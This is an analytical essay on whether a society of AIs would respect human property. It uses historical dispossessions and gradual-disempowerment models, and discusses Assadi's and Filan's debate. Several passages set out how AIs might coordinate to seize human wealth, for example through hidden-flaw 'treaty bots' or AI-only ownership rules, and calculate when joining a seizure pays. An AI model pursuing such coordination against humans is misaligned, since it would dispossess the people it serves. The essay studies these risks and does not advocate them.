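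A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* suggested that AIs could jointly design the factories that make their successors, so that each successor could prove its promises were binding. If necessary, they could first jointly design the factories that make those factories. An owner who couldn't offer such proof would be a much less attractive trading partner.

Assadi thinks AIs will coordinate better than people do but will still face the two obstacles to bargaining that Fearon described, secrets and unenforceable promises. He argues that sharing source code reveals little because a neural network is hard to understand, even for the AI that runs on it. He also points out that if parties jointly built an enforcer, which he calls a "treaty bot", one of them could build in a hidden flaw that a less sophisticated party might never find.

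These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will ever trust one another completely, but they may not need complete trust to seize human property. Suppose humans hold 5 percent of everything, and each AI thinks that if it joins a seizure, there is a 20 percent chance the other AIs will attack it next. It should refuse under the break-even rule. Now suppose a treaty bot prevents such attacks unless it has a hidden flaw, and each AI thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it does. Each AI should then join, even though the bot might fail.

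Hidden flaws would also harm humans most, because humans would be the worst at finding them. The best hope for humans is that many AIs would be nearly as bad at it. AIs that couldn't inspect a treaty bot would be outside the agreement, like humans, so they might worry about how its members treated other outsiders.

### Ants, pigs and an ice-cream seller

Even if AIs coordinated imperfectly, they could be so much better at it than people that they left people out, just as humans don't make contracts with ants. Grace (2023) argues on the AI Impacts blog that we don't make contracts with ants because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean pipes, mend cracks or guard crops. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that $5 a day in sugar would be enough to hire one. She thinks the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, a job for which human cleaners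 in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

The comparison with ants exaggerates how hard it would be for AIs and people to trade, because they can talk to each other. Grace concedes, though, that people may one day be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. Her example also concerns work, not property. She notes that the most anyone could take from ants by force is their dirt and a few crumbs, whereas humans own mines, factories and cities. An AI that wanted these might take them even if it could trade with humans for work, just as a builder who wants the land under an ants' nest doesn't consider what work the ants could do if they could talk.

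On AXRP, Filan argued that superintelligent AIs might use forms of agreement that people could no more understand than an ant could understand a joint-stock company. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure, even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. In Assadi's view, each party gets the property rights it can understand, provided both started out under the same law.

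The ice-cream seller example shows that a large gap in sophistication isn't enough to make a stronger party steal. But the seller is protected by more than Amazon's fear that its own property would be taken next. Police and courts would come to his aid, voters would be outraged, and the executives who ordered the theft could go to prison. The people who run Amazon also have relatives, friends and their own old age to think about. Human owners would be in the seller's position only if AIs maintained courts open to humans.

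Filan thought the example showed that such leaps in coordination are rare, but he said it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered all of them. His most concrete suggestion was an accurate simulation of another mind, which would let an AI test a business partner in a thousand situations before signing anything. Assadi replied that people might be able to use such tools too. If some AIs couldn't, they would share the humans' fear of being the next to lose their property.

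Filan then asked about pigs. A pig can't understand a company, but it seems to understand that it doesn't want to die, and people kill it anyway, without worrying that they are setting a bad example for AIs that may one day be stronger than humans. Assadi answered that animals don't respect the rule either, since they kill one another and sometimes people. He added that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, while every AI will know that newer AIs are coming.

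Filan objected that an AI's fear of being next has nothing to do with whether the victim behaves well, which seems correct. The second answer is better, but there is some weak evidence against it. People who work on AI risk have thought about stronger minds for years, yet Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again.

### A rule for AIs alone

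AIs might be able to exclude humans from property rights without advanced technology, by agreeing that only AIs can own things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he is a thief. AIs could likewise strictly respect one another's property while taking whatever humans have, without being inconsistent. Lermen makes the same point in *On Owning Galaxies*, writing that humans "wouldn't be parties to their agreements".

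A line between AIs and humans threatens Assadi's argument more than Filan's line between useful and useless owners, because an AI can't become human the way it can become useless. Even the weakest AI, with only a year of useful work left, could support a rule that protected only AIs without endangering its own savings, as the last row of the table shows. The AIs would also have more to divide among themselves than under a rule that included humans.

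Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans. Most groups that could go to war with each other don't, and he sees no reason why the sides wouldn't be mixtures of both. Current AIs have learned from human writing, and he finds that their values are often closer to his own than most people's are. He warns that laws denying AIs any rights would make the division between AIs and humans more obvious, as slavery did in Haiti, where rebels who had been enslaved went on to kill the French indiscriminately. If he is right, the four US states that have ruled out AI personhood have already made that division more obvious.

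Assadi expects AIs to reason like the pastor Martin Niemöller, who famously described not speaking out when the Nazis came for other groups before they came for him. Niemöller is an awkward example because, as Assadi explains, he had supported Hitler and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. He did nothing for as long as he trusted that the regime would leave his own group alone. AIs might trust a distinction between themselves and humans for much longer, since it is easier to check who belongs to which group.

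Mixed ownership could make it harder to draw a line between human and AI property. Suppose a woman owns a building worth 100 and owes 60 on it to a bank that belongs to AIs. If other AIs take the building and cancel all claims on it, the bank loses 60, so it has a strong reason to object. Assadi similarly says that AIs might fear for their employees and trading partners even if they felt safe themselves. But the thieves could avoid the bank's objection by honouring the loan and taking only the woman's 40. Mixed ownership protects humans to the extent that their claims are hard to separate from the AIs' claims.

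We also can't use the idea of a focal point to predict which rule AIs will choose. Each AI has a reason to defend human property titles if it expects the others to defend them, but it can safely ignore those titles if it expects the others to ignore them. Human law has the advantage of already being in place, and AIs that wanted to replace it would have to agree on when and how to switch. Assadi's argument works only if they would lose more by switching than they would gain by taking human property.

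### Conditions that pull against each other

Assadi's argument holds only if there are many AIs with different abilities that all depend on one another. They must develop gradually and acquire their property under the same law as humans. (He accepts that taking everything may have been rational for the settlers of Tasmania, who shared no law with the people there.) Newer AIs must also keep making older ones obsolete, and AIs must have no easy way to leave humans out.

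These conditions are hard to meet together. Obsolescence has to come soon enough for an AI to worry about it. But the faster each new AI outclasses the last, the more likely one is to outgrow all the others, and the less time AIs will have to become dependent on human law. Better coordination among AIs would help them stop thieves, but it would also help them agree to exclude humans.

The risk that at least one AI will take human property grows with the number of AIs. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. If the AIs decide independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 5 percent with 10 AIs, 39 percent with 100, and 99 percent with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have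 policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

The other AIs' response to the first theft would probably matter more than the theft itself. People keep buying houses despite daily burglaries because they expect the police and the courts to treat burglary as a crime. If the other AIs made the first thief return the property, human property rights could be more secure than before, but if they did nothing, every AI would learn that it could take from humans without being punished.

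The AIs must also have property to lose. Assadi would give it only to AIs with consistent goals of their own, which he thought the models of early 2026 lacked. Filan asked why a company would spend heavily to train an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over their earnings willingly, or that the law could give the company a share. Filan noted that if companies could reliably train AIs to hand over their earnings, they could presumably also make them respect humans, and the property rights would hardly be needed. Assadi agreed that the rights would add little if that control lasted forever, but he expects the values of AIs to drift over many generations and wants the property system in place before they do.

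He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if governments follow his advice, and at perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, and he says property rights can't solve that problem. He also expects that wars and revolutions will continue in a world of many AIs, and that some owners will lose their property in them.

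## What happened when stronger groups met weaker owners?

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how often conquerors have taken everything. On AXRP, Filan suggested that conquerors have often taken a lot, and Assadi agreed that taking part of a people's property was sometimes economically rational, though not necessarily just. Even a partial taking can leave owners with very little. Economists have studied in detail how the United States acquired Native American land, at first mainly by purchase and later with much more fighting.

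### Buying land and fighting for it

In 1790 the federal government had little money and almost no army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), Carlos, Feir and Redish argue that Native nations held the stronger bargaining position at the time. They arguably had better weapons too, since bows were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload. The government concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war over the settlements of a few intruders would cost everyone else "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders.

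In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why purchase later gave way to war. They borrowed the theory of lawsuits, in which two sides with conflicting claims usually settle because a trial would cost both money. According to the summary in Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, each side in the model first decides whether to press or drop its claim to a piece of land. If both press, they then decide whether to bargain or fight.

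The second decision depends on how hard it is to fight and how hard it is to bargain. Fighting becomes more attractive if one side gets better weapons or someone else pays for its soldiers, and bargaining becomes harder if nobody can tell who owns the land or who has the authority to sell it. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, eastern nations were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their boundaries, so settlers could buy from them fairly easily. Plains nations followed the bison and had more trouble enforcing claims to particular land.

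In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with a one-line addition to a spending bill. Access Genealogy reproduces a count of 1,065 actions between regular troops and Native Americans from 1866 to 1891, or about 41 a year.

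Anderson and McChesney gave much of the blame to the standing army. Before the Mexican War of 1846–48, settlers who wanted to take land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Professional soldiers then did the fighting for them, and many had careers that depended on war. In a regression from Anderson's later book, quoted by Birzer (2017) in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, the Mexican War accounts for almost 11 extra battles a year and the Civil War for about 25. The Independent Institute's strongly partisan article *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* uses the same study to argue that settlers and railway companies used the army to make the public pay for their land.

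In a made-up example, some settlers want land worth 100, which they could buy for 40. They would have a 90% chance of winning a war for it, but the war would cost their side 60. If the settlers have to pay for the war themselves, their expected gain is 30 from fighting (90 − 60) and 60 from buying (100 − 40), so they buy. If taxpayers cover nine-tenths of the war's cost, the settlers' expected gain from fighting rises to 84 (90 − 6), so they ask for the army, even though buying would still be better for the country as a whole.

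The timing alone can't prove that the army was responsible. Railways, mass immigration and the move onto the Plains came in the same decades, and the nations that still held land by then may have been those least willing to sell. The United States also used force on a large scale before the Mexican War, against the Seminoles in Florida and the Cherokees in Georgia. But whatever the army's share of the blame, people are more willing to fight when others bear the cost.

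If a single dominant AI seized land from humans, it would have to deal with all the resulting damage itself. In a society of AIs, one AI might start a fight with humans that left the AIs worse off as a group, if it got the land and the others had to deal with the damage.

### What a treaty was worth

Counts of treaties and battles show how peacefully land changed hands, but not how much its owners got for it. Fearon's bargaining model implies that owners who would almost certainly lose a war may settle without fighting and still get very little.

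Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested this idea on the treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, according to the Independent Institute. That is about 6 cents an acre, while the government charged settlers at least $1.25. The government then failed to make the payments.

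In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades accepts that the United States took few acres by direct force, but rejects the sharp division between raiding and trading and describes a range of methods between them, including threats and fraud. Kades argues that the colonists chose whatever mixture took the fewest resources, and would have been more brutal if brutality had taken fewer. Disease killed many of the owners, and settlers thinned out the game that others lived on, which weakened the owners' position before negotiations began. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses game theory to make a similar point, that colonisers acted before land deals to undermine the other side's ability to refuse.

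The law also kept prices down by eliminating rival buyers. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native nations, so a nation that disliked the government's offer had no one else to sell to. Competition among AIs might fail to protect human owners for the same reason. The AIs could agree that only one of them would buy from humans, and they would all have a reason to do so if they shared the savings.

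Stronger groups sometimes rejected even treaties that gave them most of the land. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The US Senate refused to ratify the 18 treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. A California senator explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging there became profitable.

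Enforcement against intruders had been failing for decades. Congress authorised the army to remove squatters in 1807, but the army rarely did. Squatters could vote for the people who commanded the army, which most of the owners could not do, and they gained political power as the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. In 1830 Congress began giving squatters the first right to buy the land they had occupied, and in 1841 it made that right permanent.

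Owners kept more of their land where settlers wanted it less. Officials pressed the Native communities of Michigan to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money from earlier treaties. Carlos and colleagues think these communities resisted removal more successfully than the Native nations of Georgia probably because Michigan's soil and climate attracted fewer settlers. The French colonists around the Bay of Fundy also lived in unusual peace with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century. They farmed tidal marshes they had drained, so they had little reason to take other land.

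### The Cherokees go to court

The Cherokees did nearly everything a weaker owner could do to join the stronger party's legal system. They signed treaties, wrote a constitution modelled on that of the United States, and published a newspaper. Supporters of removal said the Cherokees had made little economic progress, but Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found from the 1835 Cherokee census that most households produced more food than they needed. Their success didn't protect them from removal. According to *Cherokee Removal*, the signs that they meant to stay made white settlers and Georgia's leaders more determined to get rid of them, and in 1829 prospectors found gold on their land.

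Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and Georgia claimed authority over Cherokee territory. The Cherokees sued, but in 1831 the Supreme Court called them a "domestic dependent nation" and declined to block the state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The Court had no soldiers to enforce the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson supported removal. Georgia gave the land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the east, and the government treated it as binding although most of the nation rejected it. The army then forced the rest to march to what is now Oklahoma.

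Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that Jackson's policy was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Other nations saw that the United States didn't keep its word, so they became harder to negotiate with and later wars became worse. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers out. He thinks Jefferson's earlier plan would have worked better. Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, which would have let them live on much less land and give up the rest.

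Removal certainly cost more than its supporters promised. An exhibit on the history site Bunk puts the cost of the whole removal programme at more than 40 times the original estimate. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The Price of Cherokee Removal*, estimate that American taxpayers paid about 44 percent of the total social cost of removing the Cherokees. The cost to the Cherokees, as a share of a year's income, was greater than that of any major war to the American population. Their largest loss was the unpaid value of their land. (Gregg and Wishart also think that considerably fewer people died than the usual figure of 4,000.)

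But the project made some Americans very rich. Cotton planters moved onto the land that Native nations had left, and Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per head than any other states, according to Bunk. The planters' wealth came from the labor of enslaved people as well as from the land. Taxpayers and the Cherokees bore most of the losses, while lottery winners and planters got most of the benefit. The policy could therefore make sense for the people who pushed for it even if it was wasteful for the country.

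Assadi's point about reputation is harder to confirm. Carlos and colleagues studied 1,855 present-day counties whose land first passed to the United States between 1790 and 1871. About half had passed by the end of the 1820s, and the rest followed in the four decades after the Removal Act. Broken promises may have made the remaining nations less willing to sign, but they didn't stop the United States from getting the land. The terms also seem to have become worse for the owners. The political scientist Arthur Spirling studied the language of the treaties and found that it grew harsher over the century. Many nations may have distrusted the government and signed anyway because they had no better choice.

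Jefferson's plan isn't reassuring either, even though it is the version of this history that Assadi prefers. On AXRP, Assadi described it as a semi-coerced sale that might have left the Cherokees with about a tenth of their land, and judged it economically rational.

### Tasmania and the Indian princes

The case nearest to total dispossession is Tasmania, where several thousand Aboriginal people lived when British colonists arrived in 1803. The colonists wanted the grassland for sheep. By the late 1820s the two sides were at war, and in 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the Aboriginal people out. The operation captured only two people, but the Tasmanians, unlike the colonists, couldn't replace their losses. In the early 1830s the colonists moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, and by 1847 fewer than 50 were left.

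Besides the lack of a shared law, Assadi gives another reason why AIs need not act as the colonists did in Tasmania. Rising seas had cut the island off for some 12,000 years, and its people had lost many technologies, so the gap between them and the colonists was enormous from the first meeting. He adds that the colonists had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

The last claim is doubtful. The historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the surviving fighters stopped in 1831 because a government agent negotiated with them, and that the government then broke its side of the agreement. If Reynolds is right, the Aboriginal Tasmanians could negotiate a deal but could not enforce it. They also had little to offer in exchange for being left alone, because convicts already did much of the colonists' work. A community descended partly from Aboriginal women and the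 sealers of the nearby islands still lives there.

In British India, by contrast, some owners kept much of what they had. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed about two-fifths of the land and roughly a quarter of the population. They had lost control of foreign policy, and the British could depose a prince who displeased them, but most kept their palaces and revenues.

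The British had been less restrained in the 1840s and 1850s, when the East India Company annexed several states, sometimes because a ruler had died without a natural heir. After the rebellion of 1857, in which many princes helped the British but some dispossessed rulers fought them, the Crown promised to respect the princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states. The British governed hundreds of millions of people with only about a thousand senior civil servants, so they needed allies who could keep order and collect taxes. Assadi gives a similar explanation for why the Spanish made Aztec royalty into nobles. He also notes that the Mongols dropped a plan to turn China into pasture when an adviser suggested taxing the Chinese instead.

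These conquerors left property with people who could help them govern. For India's princes, the arrangement ended when the new Indian state no longer needed them. The state took Hyderabad by force in 1948, and in 1971 it abolished the pensions that its constitution had guaranteed to the former rulers. An AI that could run a country without human help would not have the conquerors' reason for leaving people their property.

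### What general seizure did to Russia

Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and took grain from peasants by force. Assadi cites this policy as an argument against seizing property. He says industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The population of Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) fell by almost 60 percent.

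Russia was also fighting a civil war. For much of that time the Bolsheviks were cut off from the coal of the Donets basin and the oil of Baku, and factories without fuel would have stopped under any owner. The armies also took men and horses from the farms. The economists Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison, who reconstructed Russia's national accounts in 2011, found that the economy held up better in the First World War than earlier estimates had suggested and did correspondingly worse in the civil war. The world war therefore explains less of the collapse than those estimates implied, but this finding doesn't separate the effects of the civil war from those of the policy. The main fighting in European Russia ended in November 1920, and Lenin began to restore private trade in March 1921. Because the two changes came only four months apart, either could have caused the recovery that followed.

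A peasant who expected officials to take any surplus had a reason to plant only what the family would eat. Cities depended heavily on illegal traders for food. A better test came a decade later, when Stalin forced peasants to hand over their land and animals to collective farms in peacetime. Many killed their animals rather than give them up. The Soviet Union had about 70 million cattle in 1928 and fewer than 40 million in 1933, and millions of people died in the famine of 1932–33. Industry, which the state already owned, grew quickly over the same years.

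Seizing property from people who are producing something can therefore do enormous damage, even without a civil war. For idle owners, the closest comparison may be Japan after the Second World War. Under a 1946 law, the state bought all the farmland of landlords who lived elsewhere, and most of what other landlords rented out. Inflation soon made the payments nearly worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from almost half to about a tenth. Farm output didn't collapse, and people went on investing in factories and shops. Most of them weren't landlords, and they could see that the state had singled landlords out.

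Assadi's argument about the fear of being next depends on the idea that nobody can rob idle owners without frightening everyone else. Japan's experience counts against that idea, but it is a single case under military occupation, and the land went to the people who farmed it, which gave them a new reason to work.

### Weak owners who are safe today

Hundreds of millions of people own things that they couldn't defend. Retirees are the obvious example, but Assadi admits that humans have special norms about old people, which limits the comparison with idle humans. Retirees have children who would object if someone robbed their parents, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. Retirees also vote more than young people do. In recent American presidential elections, about three-quarters of people over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25.

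Human owners would have few of these protections against AIs. AIs would not be their children and need not expect to become human. Human votes would help only if whoever controlled the police accepted the election result. The Cherokees won a court ruling, but it did not protect them because those with the power to enforce it did not accept it.

Small states are another example. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and no army, which would have put it in danger for much of history. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some point after 1816. Of these, 66 disappeared, most of them violently, but very few have died violently since 1945. Treaties now forbid conquest, and stronger states have sometimes enforced them. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. The coalition had its own reasons, including Kuwait's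 oil and fear of what Iraq would do next.

When Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, it broke a promise it had made 20 years earlier to respect Ukraine's borders. Other states imposed sanctions but sent no troops, because Russia has nuclear weapons. The same law had applied when Iraq seized Kuwait, but reversing that seizure was less dangerous. In a society of AIs, humans might get back what was taken from them, as Kuwait did, if the thief were weak compared with the other AIs, but probably not if punishing it would be dangerous.

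Absentee shareholders seem even less able to defend their property, since they may live thousands of miles from it. Norway has fewer than 6 million people, and its state investment fund holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Norway couldn't use military force to make an American company pay the fund a dividend. American courts protect the fund as they protect other shareholders, partly because the United States wants foreigners to keep investing and Americans own property abroad that other countries could take.

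That protection can disappear in a conflict. After entering the First World War, the United States seized German-owned companies while still protecting its own citizens' shares. It auctioned one of those companies, Bayer's American business, in 1918. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments of poorer countries took over hundreds of foreign-owned businesses, but they largely stopped in the 1980s, when many of them badly needed new foreign money. Investors who might bring more capital can bargain with it, but humans who already own all they will ever own, and whose savings are tiny next to the AIs', would have much less to bargain with.

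### Sorting the cases

The table compares the main cases. Its power gaps are rough judgements based on what the weaker owners could do for themselves.

| Owners | Shared legal system | Power gap | Use to the stronger side | Who bore the cost of seizure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native nations around 1790 | Treaties | Small | Allies and trading partners | Settlers and a poor government | Mostly sold land |
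| Cherokees in the 1830s | Treaties and access to courts | Large | Little | Mostly taxpayers and the Cherokees | Lost their eastern land |
| Tasmanians | None | Very large | Little | Mostly the Tasmanians | Lost everything |
| Indian princes after 1857 | Treaties | Large | Helped to govern | The British, if princes rebelled | Kept most of their revenues |
| Russian owners, 1918–21 | Yes, until the revolution | Large | Produced food and goods | Nearly everyone | Lost most property, some of it briefly |
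| Japanese absentee landlords | Yes | Large | Little | Mostly the landlords | Lost their farmland |
| Kuwait in 1990 | International law | Large | Oil, and a useful precedent | Iraq, after others intervened | Got the country back |

A shared legal system protects owners less than Assadi's argument assumes. The Cherokees were partly within the American legal system, and the Japanese landlords had always lived under Japanese law, but both lost their land. The British kept their treaties with the princes for as long as they found them useful. In most of these cases, owners did better when the stronger side needed something from them or would have suffered heavy losses by seizing their property. Russia is the exception, since the Bolsheviks robbed people they needed and suffered for it.

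These cases are too few and too closely related to yield a probability. Most involve European empires or their successors, and people on both sides chose several of them to make a point. The cases can still disprove sweeping claims. The Indian princes kept a great deal, so stronger groups don't always take everything. And treaties, a constitution and a victory in the highest court are not always enough to protect a weaker owner.

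Changes within one case are more informative than comparisons between continents. In the United States, the government remained the buyer and many institutions stayed the same for 80 years while the balance of power shifted in its favor. The government came to pay less for land than the owners could have demanded earlier, could break its promises more easily, and eventually stopped making treaties. One would expect a similar trend if AIs gradually became more powerful than humans, although nothing guarantees it.

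Human conquerors also had feelings that an indifferent AI would lack, some of which made them more likely to take land and others less likely. Many hated the people they robbed, and took land that a calmer person would have judged not worth the losses. Others felt sympathy. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97, after churches and women's groups campaigned against it.

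The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has yet met a power that could do without human labour altogether. Every human conqueror has needed other people to grow food, fight and keep order, even when it didn't need the people it was robbing. The Tasmanian colonists came closest to doing without the labour of the people they took from, because convicts could do the work, and the colonists left the island's owners with nothing.

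## Could humans lose their wealth while the law stays in place?

Japan's landlords lost their farmland under a properly enacted law. Even if the law doesn't change, owners can lose wealth by selling too cheaply, and their share of total wealth can shrink if their holdings grow more slowly than everyone else's.

Suppose people start out owning all the world's capital, worth 100, and it earns 10 percent a year. Each year they pay AIs 2 percent of their capital to manage it and spend another 3 percent on themselves. The AIs own their fees and reinvest everything at the same 10 percent. Human wealth then grows by 5 percent a year. After *t* years, people have 100 × 1.05ᵗ and the AIs have 40 × (1.10ᵗ − 1.05ᵗ).

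| Years | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 163 | 39 | 81% |
| 25 | 339 | 298 | 53% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 4,237 | 21% |
| 100 | 13,150 | about 546,000 | 2.4% |

In this scenario, nobody steals anything, and people are about 130 times richer after a century, but they own less than 3 percent of all wealth. Spending less would only slow the decline in their share. Even if they spent nothing, it would fall below half after 38 years.

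The result depends on the AIs owning what they earn. If the fee goes to a management company with human shareholders, it only moves wealth from some people to others. The laws that bar AIs from holding property would therefore prevent this, unless AIs got around them by using corporations.

### Richer, but unable to afford land

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world, for example because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

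The table can describe either outcome. Manufactured goods might become so cheap that people could buy far more than 130 times as many of them. But land on Earth is limited. If its price rose in line with total wealth, it would be about 5,600 times as high after a century, and people's savings would buy only 2.4 percent as much land as at the start.

People who already owned land might still have to pay tax on it. After a century of the growth in the table, a family with a $500,000 house and $1 million in savings would have a house worth $2.8 billion and savings of $131 million. A 1 percent property tax would come to $28 million a year, about a fifth of the savings, so the family would soon have to sell. They would get billions for the house, but every other house would be just as expensive.

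The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people already defend property taxes on the grounds that they push old people out of houses that are too big for them and make room for families. He imagines a later society that sees an acre occupied by a few humans as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds.

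Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, expected people to have secured a permanent reserve on Earth by then, since space has so much more to offer. Duvenaud asked who would promise them one. A city with one government can protect the forest next to it, he said, but if the city grows one plot at a time, whoever lives beside the last trees has a good reason to clear them. A single dominant AI could make such a promise if it wanted to, but a promise from a society of AIs would hold only if all of them kept it.

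### What happened to the landed nobility

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares human owners to Europe's aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, this small landowning class held most of the capital and controlled politics. Within a century or two, aristocrats had lost most of their economic and political importance, even in countries that had no revolution, although they had seemed well placed to finance and own the factories and railways.

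Millidge first explains that the new kinds of capital earned more than land and were much easier to expand. Landowners could have kept up by buying shares in every new business, but many of the fastest-growing firms were small and needed little outside money. Duvenaud similarly noted that while AI companies such as Anthropic were privately held, big investors could buy into them but ordinary people had no direct way to do so.

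Landlords also did badly in bargains they didn't understand. A lord knew how much wheat a field would grow, so he could set a rent that left the tenant with almost nothing. He knew much less about what a cotton mill would earn. Suppose a field yields 10 a year as farmland and 100 as the site of a mill, and the lord lets it to a mill owner for 15. The lord gains 5 and is pleased with the deal, while the mill owner gets the other 85. People who owned land or minerals could be in the lord's position in almost every deal with a superintelligence.

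People could ask another AI for advice. Duvenaud considers loyal AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts governments would let everyone have one, because a completely loyal adviser would also help its user organise protests or a coup.

Millidge adds that shareholders have little control over the managers who run their companies. Managers can, for example, issue new shares. If a company run by AIs paid them each year in new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones, someone who began with 10 percent of the company would own 3.9 percent after ten years. This would be legal if the shareholders had approved the pay scheme, perhaps on the AIs' advice.

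One objection to the comparison with aristocrats is that many of their heirs are still rich. According to probate records, the average British hereditary peer has been among the richest 1 percent of the country in most years since 1900. A common reply is that Britain is unusual, and that most nobles elsewhere joined the general population. Nobles once made up 6 to 8 percent of Poland's population and even more of Spain's, and far fewer families live on rents there today. But this is weak evidence that noble families lost their wealth, because a large share of those nobles can't have been rich to begin with.

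Sweden offers a better test because its courts listed the property of nearly every noble who died. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) compares more than 200 of these inventories from each of four years between 1750 and 1900.

| Swedish nobles | 1750 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of private wealth | 29% | 5% |
| Average wealth, compared with the average Swede | 60 times | 19 times |
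| Nobles poorer than the average Swede | 14% | 40% |
| Share of noble wealth held by the richest tenth of nobles | 70% | 82% |

This evidence gives both sides some support. The nobles' share of wealth fell by more than four-fifths, and a large minority of them ended up poorer than the average Swede, but the richest nobles still had the largest fortunes in the country. Part of the fall came from nobles becoming a smaller share of the population, rather than from bad investments. The figures imply that they shrank from about 0.5 percent of the population to less than 0.3 percent. Humans would shrink even more as a share of the population if AIs could copy themselves.

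The Swedish evidence fits Millidge's conclusion better than his explanation. Land rose from 37 to 69 percent of the high nobility's wealth over the period, so the nobles didn't stay rich by moving into industry. Land prices also rose much faster than consumer prices. If AI industry needed sites and minerals that people owned, human landowners might do well too, at least until they were taxed.

The reply about Britain is also too sweeping for the nineteenth century. Bengtsson and colleagues cite research showing that most French noble families kept most of their wealth through the Revolution, and that Prussian landowners did well from commercial farming. Many noble families in eastern Europe lost everything in the twentieth century, but mainly because revolutionary and communist governments took their land, so their losses are evidence about seizure rather than about being outgrown. *The Breakdown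 of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring and colleagues, 2025) found that titles explained significantly less of the variation in wealth in England after the Industrial Revolution, especially in the areas it changed most. This could happen without any lord becoming poorer, if enough commoners became rich.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that people would own the first AIs, whereas the lords didn't own the industrialists. If the AIs stayed loyal and handed over all they earned, their owners would keep everything, as the heirs in Trammell and Patel's essay do. Millidge thinks some of the gains would go to AIs acting for themselves, because nobody can price every deal perfectly in a fast-changing economy, and that even small losses would compound. That seems right once AIs can keep money. He doesn't expect this to make people poor, and thinks nearly everyone could live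 in great abundance while the human share shrank towards zero.

### A state that doesn't need its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments treat their citizens fairly well mostly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff the offices that carry out the law. States built schools and extended the vote partly to get better workers and more willing soldiers. If AIs did all this work and AI companies paid the taxes, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens or taking away their rights, and elections might continue but have very little effect on what it did.

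Owners could then lose much of their wealth through ordinary tax laws written by others. Britain's peers, for example, lost their veto over tax bills in 1911. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 percent in 1920 and reached 80 percent by mid-century, and peers who inherited their titles after the early 1920s left noticeably smaller fortunes. Other rich Britons also lost ground over the same decades, so the nobility wasn't singled out.

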